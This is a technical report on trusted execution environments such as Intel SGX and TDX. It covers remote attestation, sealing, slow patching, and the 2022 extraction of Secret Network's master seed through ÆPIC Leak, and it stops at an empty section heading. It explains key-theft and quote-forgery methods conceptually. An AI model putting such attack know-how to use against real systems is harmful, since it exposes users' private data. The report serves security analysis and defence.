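# How deployed systems that relied on trusted hardware have fared, and what their record means for attested AI training

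## What trusted hardware promises and how it proves it

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system and its administrator. Most processor vendors offer one. ARM has TrustZone, AMD has Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), and Intel has Software Guard Extensions (SGX). *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues, 2013) described SGX while Intel was still developing it. Software makers have since used SGX in a private blockchain, a film player and a messaging app, among other products. In each, one party sends a secret to a computer that another party controls, and relies on the processor to hide the secret from that other party.

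Trusted hardware addresses a problem that *Intel SGX Explained*, by Costan and Devadas, calls secure remote computation. The problem is how to run software on a machine that an untrusted party owns and maintains, with some guarantee that the data stay private and the program runs as intended. Fully homomorphic encryption partly solves this by letting a server compute on data it cannot decrypt, but Costan and Devadas considered it too slow for practical use and suited only to some computations. Trusted hardware is much faster, but it requires the user to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the machine's owner.

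### What an enclave isolates, and from whom

An enclave is a protected program inside a TEE. Under SGX, the processor reserves a region of memory for enclaves and blocks everything else on the machine from accessing it, including the operating system, attached devices and the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer among several virtual ones). Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service for patients' medical images. Users upload encrypted images and send the decryption keys only to the enclave, which decrypts each image, processes it and encrypts the result. The code that receives and stores the uploads can stay outside the enclave because it handles only encrypted files.

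SGX's designers assumed an attacker who already controls the operating system, the hypervisor and the firmware that starts the machine. According to *SoK* (van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, 2022), a survey of attacks on SGX, an enclave's user has to trust only the processor, its microcode (the updatable layer that implements the processor's instructions) and a few "architectural" enclaves that Intel writes and signs.

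This protection has gaps even by design. The operating system still allocates memory to the enclave, so the machine's owner can always deny it memory or shut it down. Intel also did not design SGX to prevent side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from traces such as the timing of a computation or the pattern of its memory accesses. *SGAxe*, a 2020 attack paper by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, quotes Intel's position that preventing them "is a matter for the enclave developer". Many developers relied on SGX for secure remote computation, although Costan and Devadas, who studied its first version, thought its limitations serious enough that a careful developer should not.

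### Remote attestation, step by step

Isolation is of little use to a distant user who cannot tell an enclave from an ordinary program imitating one. Remote attestation lets a TEE prove to a distant party which code it is running and that the hardware is genuine. The untrusted operating system loads the enclave's initial code and data and can therefore read them, so developers ship enclaves without secrets and deliver the secrets only after attestation. Anati and colleagues describe the sequence roughly as follows.

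1. While the enclave loads, the processor logs the contents, position and security flags of its memory pages and computes a SHA-256 hash of the log. This hash is the measurement. It becomes final when the enclave starts, and any change to the code or data produces a different value. The processor also records a hash of the public key with which the developer signed the enclave.
2. The service that holds the secret sends a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh value that stops anyone from replaying an old answer.
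3. The enclave generates a temporary key pair and hashes the public key together with its response to the challenge. A processor instruction then creates a local report, which contains the measurement, the developer's identity, the security version of the platform and this hash. An authentication code on the report shows that it originated on the same machine.
4. Intel's quoting enclave checks the authentication code and replaces it with a digital signature, using the machine's attestation key. The signed statement is known as a quote.
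5. The service verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects and checks the response to its challenge.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the secret with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the enclave has the private half.

Costan and Devadas simplify the cryptography to one exchange. The user picks a secret number *a* and sends gᵃ. The enclave picks *b* and returns gᵇ with the signature Sign_AK(gᵃ, gᵇ, M), where AK is the attestation key and M is the measurement. Both sides can now compute gᵃᵇ, which an eavesdropper cannot, and they use it as their encryption key. The signature binds the exchange to M. Without it, the machine's owner could pick *b* himself and read everything that followed.

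The measurement in a valid quote describes the enclave only at the moment it started. If an attacker later exploits a bug in the program, the measurement stays the same. Data that arrive after the start appear in a quote only if the enclave's code puts a hash of them into the field that SGX reserves for the developer's use. A relying party (the party that checks a quote and acts on it) can use the hash only if it knows which program produces the hash and has reason to think that program is sound.

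### Sealing

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it closes. To keep data for later use, it seals the data, encrypting them so that only the same enclave, or enclaves from the same developer, can read them on the same processor. The sealing keys derive from a random root key that Intel fuses into each chip during manufacture. According to the SGAxe paper, Intel keeps no record of this root key.

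The developer can seal data either to the enclave's measurement or to the developer's own identity. Sealing to the measurement means that only the same program can open the data, so even a corrected version of the enclave cannot. Sealing to the developer's identity lets later versions read what earlier ones stored, while a version number prevents older, possibly vulnerable releases from opening newer data. This second policy is more convenient, but users must trust whatever the developer signs in future.

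The quoting enclave stores the attestation key in the same way, so an attacker who breaks sealing can also break attestation. Van Schaik and colleagues used a side channel to read the sealing key of Intel's own quoting enclave, then opened its stored data and took the attestation key. The machine had all of Intel's patches installed, and the enclave had Intel's countermeasures in place.

### The trusted computing base and its repair

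The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel's *Platform TCB*, a guide for users of its attestation service, lists the processor hardware, microcode, firmware, BIOS settings and platform software as parts of the TCB. Intel can update most of these after manufacture, but it cannot change the processor's circuits or fused keys.

When a flaw becomes known, Intel starts a TCB recovery, in which it releases patched components and publishes a new reference level. Attestation checks machines against that level and marks unpatched ones as out of date. To prevent an unpatched machine from passing as patched, Intel ties the keys behind a quote to the versions of the underlying components, so an update brings new keys. A recovery restores confidence in future quotes but does not protect secrets extracted before the patch.

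The result of checking a quote is one of several statuses, and most of them leave the relying party with a decision.

| Status | Condition of the machine | What the relying party has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Up to date ("trusted" in the older scheme) | Latest patches, no known open flaw | Whether the measurement is the right one |
| Software hardening needed | Latest patches, but a flaw remains that only the enclave's own code can mitigate | Whether this enclave contains the mitigation |
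| Configuration needed | Latest patches, but a hardware setting exposes the enclave | Whether the setting is acceptable |
| Out of date | Patches missing | Whether to accept the machine anyway, and for how long |
| Revoked, or invalid signature | No basis for trust | Nothing; the quote fails |

In its specification of the verification software, Intel (2025) treats a result as strictly compliant only if it has the first status and the reference data have not expired. With the second status, a relying party cannot tell from Intel's data whether an enclave has the necessary mitigations, so someone has to inspect the code to find out.

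There are practical reasons for accepting out-of-date machines. Cloud providers need time to patch their fleets, motherboard makers can take weeks or months to distribute an update, and a sudden change of status would shut out every customer who had not yet installed it. One of the sample policies in Intel's guide accepts an old patch level for seven months. The default settings allow even more time. Under the schedule in Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, new reference data become standard 12 months after disclosure, though anyone can request the early version on the day of disclosure. For flaws disclosed on August 12, 2025, the standard data changed on August 12, 2026. During that year, a relying party that kept the default could accept a machine without the fixes as up to date.

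### Two schemes for checking a quote

Intel first designed attestation to protect the privacy of people with personal computers. An ordinary signing key would have let every website recognise the machine behind a quote. Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) avoided this with group signatures. Each processor had its own private key, but a large group of processors shared one public key, so a valid signature proved that the signer belonged to the group without revealing which processor it was. The relying party forwarded the quote to a server run by Intel, which returned a signed verdict.

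Anonymity made key theft more damaging. The SGAxe paper by van Schaik and colleagues points out that in EPID's fully anonymous mode, one stolen key could sign on behalf of a group of millions of processors. A second mode let a relying party recognize a machine it had seen before, and Intel recommended that mode by default. Revocation was also cumbersome, because each attestation took more work as more machines were revoked. The 2022 survey by van Schaik and colleagues estimated that, for $36 million, an attacker could publish the keys of about 720,000 machines in one group and lengthen each attestation in that group to about an hour.

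Intel created the newer scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), because large enterprises and service providers asked for the means to run attestation themselves. DCAP uses a chain of conventional signatures. The quoting enclave generates an attestation key, a second Intel enclave certifies it with a key rooted in the processor's fuses, and Intel publishes a certificate for that second key. The relying party can store the certificates and check quotes on its own premises, even on a computer without SGX. Intel takes no part in individual checks, but it remains the root of the chain and the source of the reference data. Each certificate is specific to one platform, so a relying party can recognise a machine and exclude it, but the certificate does not show where the machine is or who has physical access to it.

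Intel closed the EPID service on April 2, 2025, saying that many of the products that used it were no longer serviced and that newer ones support only DCAP. The older incidents, including those of 2022, therefore concern a scheme that is no longer in use. But the weakness they exploited is not unique to EPID, since it is that someone who possesses a machine can extract its signing key.

### Confidential virtual machines and attested GPUs

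Writing an enclave means splitting a program into protected and unprotected parts, which is laborious for large applications. A confidential virtual machine avoids the split by protecting a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor and the cloud provider. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The TCB is larger, though, because a TDX user has to trust everything inside the virtual machine rather than only the code in one SGX enclave.

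The attestation procedure is much the same, and in Intel's case partly identical, because an SGX enclave signs TDX quotes, according to Intel's setup guide. A theft of SGX attestation secrets on such a machine can therefore affect TDX as well. The delay in the reference data also applies to TDX. Fixes for a set of TDX flaws disclosed on February 10, 2026 become part of the standard check only on February 10, 2027. In a security review of TDX 1.5, Google says customers may hand verification to an outside service but "must ultimately own that decision".

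Most AI training runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which the main processor's protection does not cover. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since the H100 generation have a confidential mode in which they exchange encrypted data with a confidential virtual machine and sign a report on their own identity and firmware. That report does not identify the training program, so evidence about the program has to come from the virtual machine. A claim about an AI workload therefore depends on trusting at least two chips, usually from two manufacturers.

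### What a stolen attestation key breaks

TEEs are meant to provide confidentiality, which means that nobody outside the enclave can read its data, and integrity, which means that the measured program ran without interference and its output is genuine. A system may need only one of these. A contact-matching service mostly needs confidentiality. A certificate showing how a computation was carried out mostly needs integrity, since the result may be public.

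Side channels directly threaten only confidentiality, because they let an attacker read data but not alter it. The attestation key is the exception, since leaking it destroys integrity too. Van Schaik and colleagues observe that only this key distinguishes a secure enclave on genuine Intel hardware from a malicious simulator.

Suppose a thief with the stolen key takes the enclave's place in the exchange above. He chooses *b* himself, copies the measurement M of the honest program and signs (gᵃ, gᵇ, M). The signature is valid and the measurement correct, so the user encrypts her secret under gᵃᵇ, which the thief can compute and use to decrypt it. He can also run a different program, or none, and attach a quote with measurement M to any output he likes. The relying party then accepts the fabricated result as the honest program's work. In practice, van Schaik and colleagues built an emulator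 that uses extracted keys to run commercial enclaves outside SGX, and others have since forged quotes for newer hardware.

A key stolen from one machine does not give access to another machine's memory, and a thief cannot use it to get secrets from a service that sends them only to machines it already knows. Systems that admit any genuine processor are the most exposed, especially if every enclave receives the same secret. A second source of integrity also limits the damage. Researchers extracted the master key of the blockchain Secret Network. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, their account for users, explained that transactions had lost their privacy but funds were generally safe, because the ledger's integrity did not depend on SGX.

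### Four grades of failure

Reports of "broken" trusted hardware range from theoretical results to products being shut down, and can be sorted into four grades. The mildest is a flaw in principle, where researchers show that a mechanism can fail but do not defeat a product in use. One example is the SGAxe paper's analysis of what forged attestation reports would mean for the messaging app Signal. The next grade is a laboratory break of a deployed product, where researchers extract real secrets from it, normally on their own equipment. SGX.Fail describes one such case, in which the server behind the film player PowerDVD accepted forged attestation reports and released genuine disc-decryption keys.

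Known exploitation requires public evidence that somebody used a break against a system's users or owners. Withdrawal is the end of a product or feature. It can harm dependent systems more than any attack, but it doesn't necessarily have a security cause. Intel, for example, attributed the end of the EPID service to the age of the hardware.

It is hard to tell why laboratory breaks of trusted hardware outnumber known attacks, because an attack can go unnoticed. Copying a key does not alter it, an attacker who owns the machine has no break-in to hide, and a forged quote carries a valid signature. On Secret Network, an attacker only had to join like any other operator and could then extract the key offline, without hurrying. SGX.Fail concluded that nobody could be certain whether this had happened before.

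The absence of reported exploitation is more reassuring when exploitation would be likely to come to light. Let *d* be the probability that an exploitation would be public knowledge by now if it had occurred. Hearing of none multiplies the odds that one occurred by 1 − *d*, so the odds fall by 90% if *d* is 0.9 but by only 10% if *d* is 0.1. For a break of copy protection, *d* is fairly high, because pirated films have to circulate to be useful to the public. It may be close to zero for someone quietly reading other people's transactions.

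## How long known flaws stay open

The longer a flaw stays open, the more time attackers have to exploit it unnoticed. Makers of ordinary software shorten that time by sending fixes over the internet, which most computers install with little effort from their owners. SGX fixes have usually come more slowly, through motherboard manufacturers. Remote attestation could keep accepting unpatched machines for months after a fix was available.

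### Why an ordinary update is not enough

Many SGX flaws lie in the processor, and Intel repairs them with new microcode. A processor loses its microcode updates when it shuts down, so the BIOS or the operating system has to load them again at every start. Updates through the operating system can arrive fairly quickly. Van Schaik and colleagues looked at six SGX flaws disclosed between May 2018 and November 2020. Microsoft released its Windows update on the day of disclosure for two of them, a week later for a third, and 50, 83 and 83 days later for the other three.

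A microcode update loaded by the operating system comes too late for attestation. On machines that used EPID, the older attestation scheme, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started and tied them to the microcode version loaded at that point. A machine could therefore be running the fix while attestation still reported it as out of date. Intel could not rely on the operating system anyway, since SGX treats it as untrusted.

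Intel passes new microcode to motherboard vendors, who include it in BIOS updates. A BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so each vendor has to test it on each product. The owner then usually has to install it by hand, and the common advice is to do so only when necessary. Unpatched machines still pass attestation until the last step, Intel's TCB recovery.

### What the attacks leak and who can stop them

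Some SGX flaws don't go through this chain, because the enclave's developer can fix them by shipping new code. Van Schaik and colleagues sorted the published attacks by what they leak and who has to act.

| Class of attack | What the attacker gains | Who has to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Observing access patterns, for example through caches or page faults | Which code ran and which memory it touched, sometimes enough to work out a key | Mostly the developer, by writing code whose behaviour does not depend on secrets |
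| Memory errors in the enclave's code | Depends on the error; at worst, control of the enclave and its keys | The developer, for example by using a memory-safe language |
| Speculative execution, in which the processor runs enclave code ahead of time on a wrong guess | Depends on the code; at worst, any of the enclave's memory | The developer, with a compiler that inserts barriers, on a machine with current microcode |
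| Direct leaks of enclave data | Memory, register contents, sealing keys and attestation keys | Intel, with microcode and a TCB recovery |
| Power measurement and induced faults | Encryption keys and traces of what the program did | Mainly Intel, by restricting access to power and voltage controls |

Developers have good remedies for access-pattern leaks in cryptographic code, but van Schaik and colleagues considered the problem unsolved for programs in general. Intel still leaves it to developers. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026), a response to a paper on how a malicious cloud host could infer data from confidential virtual machines, points to coding practices that prevent such leaks from inside the TEE. Those practices are a lot to ask of a customer who chose a confidential virtual machine to run existing software unchanged.

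Direct leaks do the most damage to attestation. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, could read any data in the processor's nearest cache, including enclave memory and Intel's attestation keys. Several attacks in this class work without running the enclave, so the enclave's own code cannot stop them.

The survey also lists which flaws affect eight processor generations, which it dates from 2015 to 2021. Every generation has at least three flaws that required new microcode. The three oldest (Skylake, Kaby Lake and Coffee Lake) have nine each, and the newest, Rocket Lake, has three. Newer chips may be more secure, but researchers have also had less time to study them. MMIO Stale Data (2022) and Downfall (2023) affect all eight generations, so buying a newer one did not avoid them, and ÆPIC Leak (2022) affects only the two newest. Skylake's support had ended by the time researchers published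 Downfall, and the table lists no Downfall fix for it.

### How fast BIOS updates arrive

To measure the delay, van Schaik and colleagues downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The vendors' documentation was too inconsistent to rely on, so the researchers searched the files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first on a particular product to fix one of six SGX flaws that break attestation.

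The median delay between public disclosure and a first fix ranged from 25 days at HP to 125 days at Lenovo, and was 52 days for the median vendor. Delays varied widely even among one vendor's products, with some receiving the fix before disclosure and others many months after it.

These figures are uncertain in both directions. Vendors sometimes delete old updates, and if a deleted file contained the first fix, the delay looks longer than it was. The researchers also assumed that every product that could get a fix had received one by the end of the survey, which makes the delays look shorter. They relied on the upload dates on vendors' sites and did not estimate how many flaws vendors never patched. Vendors were not always to blame for a delay. For one of the six flaws, Intel released its own fix three months after acknowledging the problem.

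For comparison, the survey cites a study by Li and colleagues in which 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the time they became public. That figure counts a fix once it is released, whereas the BIOS figure counts it only once it has passed through a second company. Intel, too, sometimes has a fix ready before a flaw becomes public. The survey dates Intel's microcode for Foreshadow to the second quarter of 2018, before the flaw became public on August 14. In such cases most of the delay comes after Intel has finished its fix.

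An update also protects nobody until the owner installs it. Van Schaik and colleagues could not read BIOS versions remotely, so they could only conjecture that many machines remained unpatched. The 52 days is therefore how long a careful owner might have to wait, while an owner who doesn't install updates could stay vulnerable indefinitely.

### ÆPIC Leak, from report to recovery

Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) found in *ÆPIC Leak* that most Intel processors of the 10th, 11th and 12th generations could expose leftover cache data through the interface to the interrupt controller. Attackers could read this data directly, whereas earlier attacks had to infer secrets from noisy side channels. The attack requires administrator rights, so it matters mainly for SGX, which is meant to protect data even from administrators. The researchers extracted encryption keys and Intel's attestation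 keys from enclaves within a few seconds. They concluded that the only short-term remedies were to disable the interface or stop relying on SGX.

The researchers reported the flaw to Intel on December 5, 2021, and it became public on August 9, 2022. Those 247 days gave Intel time to prepare fixes while few people knew of the problem. The period after the flaw became public was more dangerous because, according to SGX.Fail, the attack's source code was public and affected PCs were cheap and widely available. Yet two months into that period, Intel's attestation service was still giving unpatched machines its highest status.

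Intel had planned the recovery for no later than March 7, 2023, 210 days after disclosure. In the meantime, van Schaik and colleagues used the flaw to extract the master key of Secret Network from a server they had bought. Intel moved the recovery up to November 29, 2022 after they reported this. Even so, the flaw was public for 112 days while attestation did not reject machines that had it. Some popular servers and desktops had to wait until January 2023, at least 145 days after disclosure.

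Intel deliberately delayed enforcement to give owners time to update. Intel explains that under EPID, the same grace period applied to every relying party, although some wanted a longer one and others wanted none. Technical problems could extend the delay. Intel had planned to start enforcing an earlier set of fixes on July 19, 2022, but postponed this, aiming to start no later than April 18, 2023. It cited feedback from partners and malfunctions on some of the affected products.

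During the 112 days, accepting only machines with the highest status gave a developer no more protection against ÆPIC Leak than accepting any machine. The affected processors still did not get a clean result after the recovery. Intel's list of attestation responses gives a machine with the ÆPIC fixes the status "software hardening needed", with an added warning if hyper-threading (running two threads on one core) is on. Intel had changed its SGX development kit as well as the microcode, so developers also had to update their enclaves.

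Nobody knows whether criminals or spies used the flaw in that time. Borrello and colleagues had no data on exploitation and warned that an attack might leave no traces in ordinary logs. Customers renting virtual machines could not have carried out the attack, but an administrator at the cloud provider plausibly could have.

### The developer's dilemma

Because updates are slow, developers of SGX products must decide whether to accept machines that aren't fully patched. If they reject these machines, they shut out users who are waiting for a BIOS update, who don't know how to install one, or whose motherboard will never get one. If they accept them, anyone who owns such a machine can use a published attack to take the secrets that the enclave was supposed to protect. The makers of the film player PowerDVD chose to accept unpatched machines. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that the market pushes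 vendors towards this kind of compromise, since several SGX flaws can appear in a year and each takes months to patch.

The choice is harder for those who don't own the machines. A company that runs its own servers can schedule the updates and refuse to send secrets to any server that has missed one. A company that sells software to the public doesn't have that control. A permissionless network, which anyone with qualifying hardware may join, is in a still worse position because an attacker can deliberately join with a vulnerable machine.

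Developers can reduce the damage without resolving the dilemma. SGX.Fail, by van Schaik and colleagues, recommends using several separate keys instead of one master key, so that a single broken machine exposes less. It also suggests restricting access while a flaw is open, for example by admitting new machines only by invitation. A network could also automatically stop registering new machines as soon as a serious flaw becomes public, without waiting for Intel. All of these measures have drawbacks. An invitation system, for example, requires someone to decide whom to trust, which many developers adopted trusted hardware to avoid.

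A temporary freeze also comes too late to protect any secret that a vulnerable machine already holds. Such a secret is at risk from the time the first vulnerable machine receives it, which may be long before anyone publishes the flaw.

### The limits of revocation

Revocation can be a gentler remedy because it excludes only the machines whose keys have been stolen, but it works only if someone knows which keys those are. A thief who uses a key sparingly instead of publishing it may never be noticed.

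Under EPID, revocation also slowed attestation for every machine in the group. Van Schaik and colleagues estimated that a deliberate slowdown would take 720,000 machines and $36 million, which works out to $50 a machine and roughly five milliseconds of delay for every revoked key. They did not test this experimentally, but their estimate means that revocation could not have coped with large-scale key theft. Intel would have had to choose between accepting stolen keys and making the service unusable for the uncompromised machines in the group.

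The newer scheme, DCAP, avoids this problem because relying parties check certificates against a revocation list, though they must keep the list up to date. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how researchers extracted an attestation key with a memory interposer, a device placed between the processor and a memory module. The attack exploits a weakness that a microcode patch cannot remove. The researchers also set up a bot that produced forged quotes with a genuine key. Intel updated its revocation lists in response, but warned that the sample verification tool supplied with the bot would still accept the quotes because it used a stored copy of the old list. The tool was only a demonstration, but a real service with an outdated list would also accept them.

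Intel eventually excludes old processors. When support for a processor ends, Intel stops assessing it for new flaws, and from the next TCB recovery the processor can no longer get a positive result under the reference data. This protects relying parties from unmaintained hardware, but an owner can lose attestation without any sign that their machine has been compromised.

### Whether the delay has shortened

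Since 2022, the delay has disappeared for relying parties that request the newest reference data and has grown for those that keep Intel's default. In *Act now*, a post for the security company Fortanix, Beekman (2025) reports that under DCAP the default data used to arrive about six weeks after the early version. Intel's earlier guidance said six to eight weeks. The gap widened to as much as six months for the March 2024 recovery and to twelve months for the November 2024 recovery. Intel has kept it at twelve months for recoveries since then.

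| Flaws disclosed | When the standard check requires the fixes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| August 9, 2022 (ÆPIC Leak, under EPID) | November 29, 2022, or January 2023 for some machines | 112 days or more |
| March 12, 2024 | Up to six months later | Up to 6 months |
| November 12, 2024 | A year later | 12 months |
| May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 | 12 months |
| August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 | 12 months |
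| February 10, 2026 (TDX only) | February 10, 2027 | 12 months |

On August 11, 2026, after the February recovery, Intel (2026) disclosed three more flaws in the TDX module, its software for managing confidential virtual machines. Intel's own employees had found them. The company rated the advisory high severity and told users to get the new version of the module from their system's manufacturer.

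The longer gap meant that several versions of the reference data were valid at once, and a verifier relying only on Intel's root certificate could not tell which was the newest. A cloud provider could therefore present an older version and put off its updates for up to a year without the customer noticing. Beekman writes that Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024 and that Intel began publishing signed version numbers in April 2025. These help only if the verifier compares them. Fortanix sells attestation products and uses the post to promote them, but Intel's account of the changes matches Beekman's. Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel confirms the twelve-month gap in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* and explains how to look up the latest number.

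The delivery of fixes has improved more clearly. An operating system can now load new Intel microcode and have attestation recognise it without a new BIOS. The owner has to close all enclaves, update the security version and start the enclaves again. One of the May 2025 fixes could reach older SGX processors this way. The February 2026 fixes required only a new TDX module, which some systems can replace while running and others after a restart. But several of the August 2025 fixes for server processors still needed a BIOS update, so some fixes still depend on motherboard vendors.

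The new route has had early problems too. Scott_R_Intel reported in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that, after the May 2025 recovery, Intel's service wrongly required a BIOS update when an update loaded by the operating system should have been enough. The error affected only relying parties that had asked for the early data, so the most cautious customers risked rejecting properly patched machines. This is a small argument for staying with the default.

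These dates don't show how long flaws remain private before disclosure, which is harder to trace. Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*, reviewed TDX in the second and third quarters of 2025 and published their report in February 2026. Any flaw from that review that first became public in the February advisories had been private for at least four months and possibly as long as ten, compared with eight for ÆPIC Leak.

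It is unclear whether AMD's SEV-SNP does better. The best available evidence is indirect. In their BIOS survey, van Schaik and colleagues also measured how long new microcode took to reach BIOS updates, whether or not it fixed a security flaw. The median was 98 days for AMD and 61 for Intel. At Lenovo the AMD figure was 1,043 days, which the researchers suspected was a product of their method. They could not explain the difference between AMD and Intel, and they did not separate the server processors that support SEV-SNP from the rest. The figures suggest that AMD's microcode faced similar delays at motherboard vendors, but they cannot be used to tell how quickly SEV-SNP attestation comes to require a fix.

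## Secret Network: one master key in every enclave

Secret Network is a public blockchain that runs private applications inside SGX enclaves. Slow patches put it at particular risk because anyone with qualifying hardware could join, and every machine that joined received a copy of the same master key. Private applications had been running on it since September 2020, and by early October 2022 its tokens had a market value of about $150 million. Van Schaik and colleagues describe it as the first TEE-based blockchain to reach significant adoption.

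### Public consensus, private contracts

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, maintain jointly. A smart contract is a program on that ledger that stores data and moves assets according to its own rules. On most blockchains anyone can read all the data, including who paid whom. Developers who wanted privacy had mostly used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, but these take a lot of computation. Secret Network instead runs the contracts inside enclaves.

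Consensus, the process by which nodes agree on which transactions happened and in what order, takes place outside the enclaves. It uses proof of stake, in which operators must deposit tokens as security before they can propose new blocks of transactions. In October 2022 only the 80 nodes with the largest deposits could propose blocks, and joining them required a deposit of at least 38,692 SCRT (the network's own coin), or about $35,100. Once the nodes agree on a transaction, their enclaves decrypt it, run the contract and store the result in encrypted form.

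Since all the nodes execute the same contracts, they need the same keys. Secret Network derived these keys from a random 256-bit number, the consensus seed, which it created when the network started. One derived key encrypted the contracts' stored data, including account balances. Another was the private half of a key pair, and users encrypted their messages with the public half.

SGX.Fail explains how the message encryption works. Let *x* be the network's private key and P = *x*G its public key, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. A user picks a secret number *y*, computes *y*P and derives an encryption key from it. She publishes the encrypted message together with *y*G. An enclave computes *x*(*y*G), which equals *y*P, and derives the same key. All users depend on the same *x*, so anyone who learns it can take *y*G from the public ledger and read any message ever sent under P.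 The network did not change the seed, and therefore *x*, until 2023.

### How a new node received the seed

A new node obtained the seed through remote attestation, in a sequence that van Schaik and colleagues reconstructed from the network's code.

1. The new node's enclave created a temporary key pair.
2. The node sent a quote to Intel's attestation service, received a signed verdict and published the verdict and its public key in a transaction on the ledger.
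3. The enclaves of existing nodes checked Intel's signature, compared the new enclave's measurement with their own and checked that the platform had an acceptable security status.
4. If everything matched, they encrypted the seed with the new node's public key and put the result on the ledger.
5. The new enclave decrypted the seed and sealed it to the machine's disk.

After that, the node could restart without attesting again. Even if Intel later marked the machine as out of date, the seed would still be on its disk.

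Registering a node required no deposit. A node without a stake could not propose blocks, but it received the same seed as the largest operator. The developers chose this design because services for programmers and websites that display the ledger need to query the encrypted data. The deposit therefore protected the ledger but not the seed. Becoming a block producer cost tens of thousands of dollars, but obtaining a sealed copy of the seed required only a suitable computer.

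The number of copies mattered as much as the price. If each of *n* machines has an independent probability *p* of having an owner who extracts the seed, the seed stays secret with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 100 machines and a *p* of 1%, that is only about 37%. These figures are illustrative, and machines with the same processor would tend to fail together, but every additional node gave one more owner the chance to try to extract the seed.

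### The 2022 extraction

Members of the network's community believed that ÆPIC Leak did not affect them. According to the project's documentation, nodes had to support Intel's Server Platform Services, and Borrello and colleagues had not attacked any processor that did. Van Schaik and colleagues found a server processor recent enough to have the flaw, in the Rocket Lake generation, and bought an HPE ProLiant server that contained it. During the disclosure, they learned that the documentation was wrong and that the network accepted machines that were not servers, which exposed it to attacks on laptop processors too.

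Intel's attestation service was still giving such machines its highest status. The researchers followed the project's public setup instructions and registered the server without a stake, and their enclave received the seed. The enclave ran the correct program on a genuine Intel processor, so the quote was accurate on both points. The researchers then used ÆPIC Leak on their own server to extract the seed.

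The researchers had started as two separate teams, and both succeeded. One applied ÆPIC Leak directly to Secret Network's software, while the other used the group's emulator for running enclaves outside SGX. An outside attacker would not have had the emulator, which was unpublished at the time. SGX.Fail concluded from both teams' experience that any motivated security expert would eventually have managed the extraction.

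To protect users, the researchers tested the seed only on their own data. They decrypted one of their own transactions on the main network and recovered the recipient and the amount. They also created a private NFT, a token that represents ownership of a digital item, and used the seed to reveal an image in it that only the owner should have been able to see. For the test network, they set up a public service that could decrypt any transaction.

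To prove to outsiders that they had the key without publishing it, the researchers signed a message with the main network's private key, *x*, which only enclaves should have known. Anyone could check the signature against the public key P and confirm from the network's certificate that P was the right key. The researchers say they then disposed of the private keys for the main network. They broke the deployed product in a laboratory, but the secret they extracted was protecting real users' data at the time.

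The researchers also extracted the server's attestation key. They conjectured that an attacker with such a key could run an entire Secret Network node outside SGX and have the other nodes send the seed straight to it.

### What fell and what held

The seed could decrypt every message sent to a contract and all the data the contracts stored. Those contracts included an exchange, a lending system and collections of private NFTs, including one by Quentin Tarantino. Van Schaik and colleagues were most concerned about bulk financial surveillance. With the seed, they could have reconstructed the balances and transfer histories of all the network's private tokens, including private versions of Ether and the dollar-linked coin USDC. Someone with the seed could also have read trades as they arrived and placed orders ahead of them.

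The leak exposed past messages because a blockchain keeps its history and lets anyone copy it. The encrypted messages had been public since their senders posted them, and only the secrecy of the seed had kept others from reading them. Once the seed leaked, the whole history since launch became readable. The developers could replace the seed, but they could not recall copies of the old ledger.

The seed let its holder read transactions but not spend other people's coins or produce blocks, because those depend on keys and deposits outside the enclaves. SGX.Fail acknowledges that the project's documentation had said an SGX compromise would break privacy and leave the ledger intact, but disputes its claim that such compromises were only theoretical or needed a laboratory. It also notes that funds were not safe in every case, because some NFTs carry secret login keys in their private data, and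 a thief who read those keys could take what they protect.

This assurance about funds covered only a failure of SGX. In June 2026 an attacker took about $4.67 million through the bridge between Secret Network and another network, Axelar. According to BTC-ECHO's *Angreifer plündert Krypto-Bridge*, a contract on the bridge failed to check which channel incoming messages came from, so the attacker could fake deposits, create tokens and exchange them for real assets. The article reports no break of an enclave. The theft went unnoticed for seven days, until an ordinary transfer failed because the reserves were too low. Copying the seed would not have changed any balance, so it would not have caused a shortfall that someone could notice.

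### The 56 days before the freeze

ÆPIC Leak became public on August 9, 2022, and Secret Network stopped registering new nodes on October 4. SGX.Fail calls these 56 days the most critical period. During this time anyone could read about the flaw, buy an affected machine and register it.

SGX.Fail divides the attack into a preparation phase and an exploitation phase. To prepare, an attacker had to register a vulnerable machine, which took no particular expertise but was no longer possible after October 4. The attacker could then extract the seed from that machine at any later time, though this step required expertise. Someone who registered in September 2022 could have learned the technique a year later and still recovered the seed. The freeze stopped new vulnerable machines from obtaining the seed, but those registered earlier still had their copies.

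Some of those copies predated the 56 days. An operator who had joined in good faith before August might unknowingly have had a vulnerable processor. SGX.Fail points out that such operators had unintentionally prepared the attack and might later decide to complete it.

The researchers confirmed on October 1 that the flaw affected the network and, according to Secret Network (2022), notified SCRT Labs, the company behind the software, on October 3. The next day, SCRT Labs imposed the freeze by revoking the credential that linked the network to Intel's attestation service, so new nodes could no longer get a signed verdict. The company could act this quickly because it alone controlled a credential that every new node needed, even though the network was permissionless.

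### Whether anyone else took the seed

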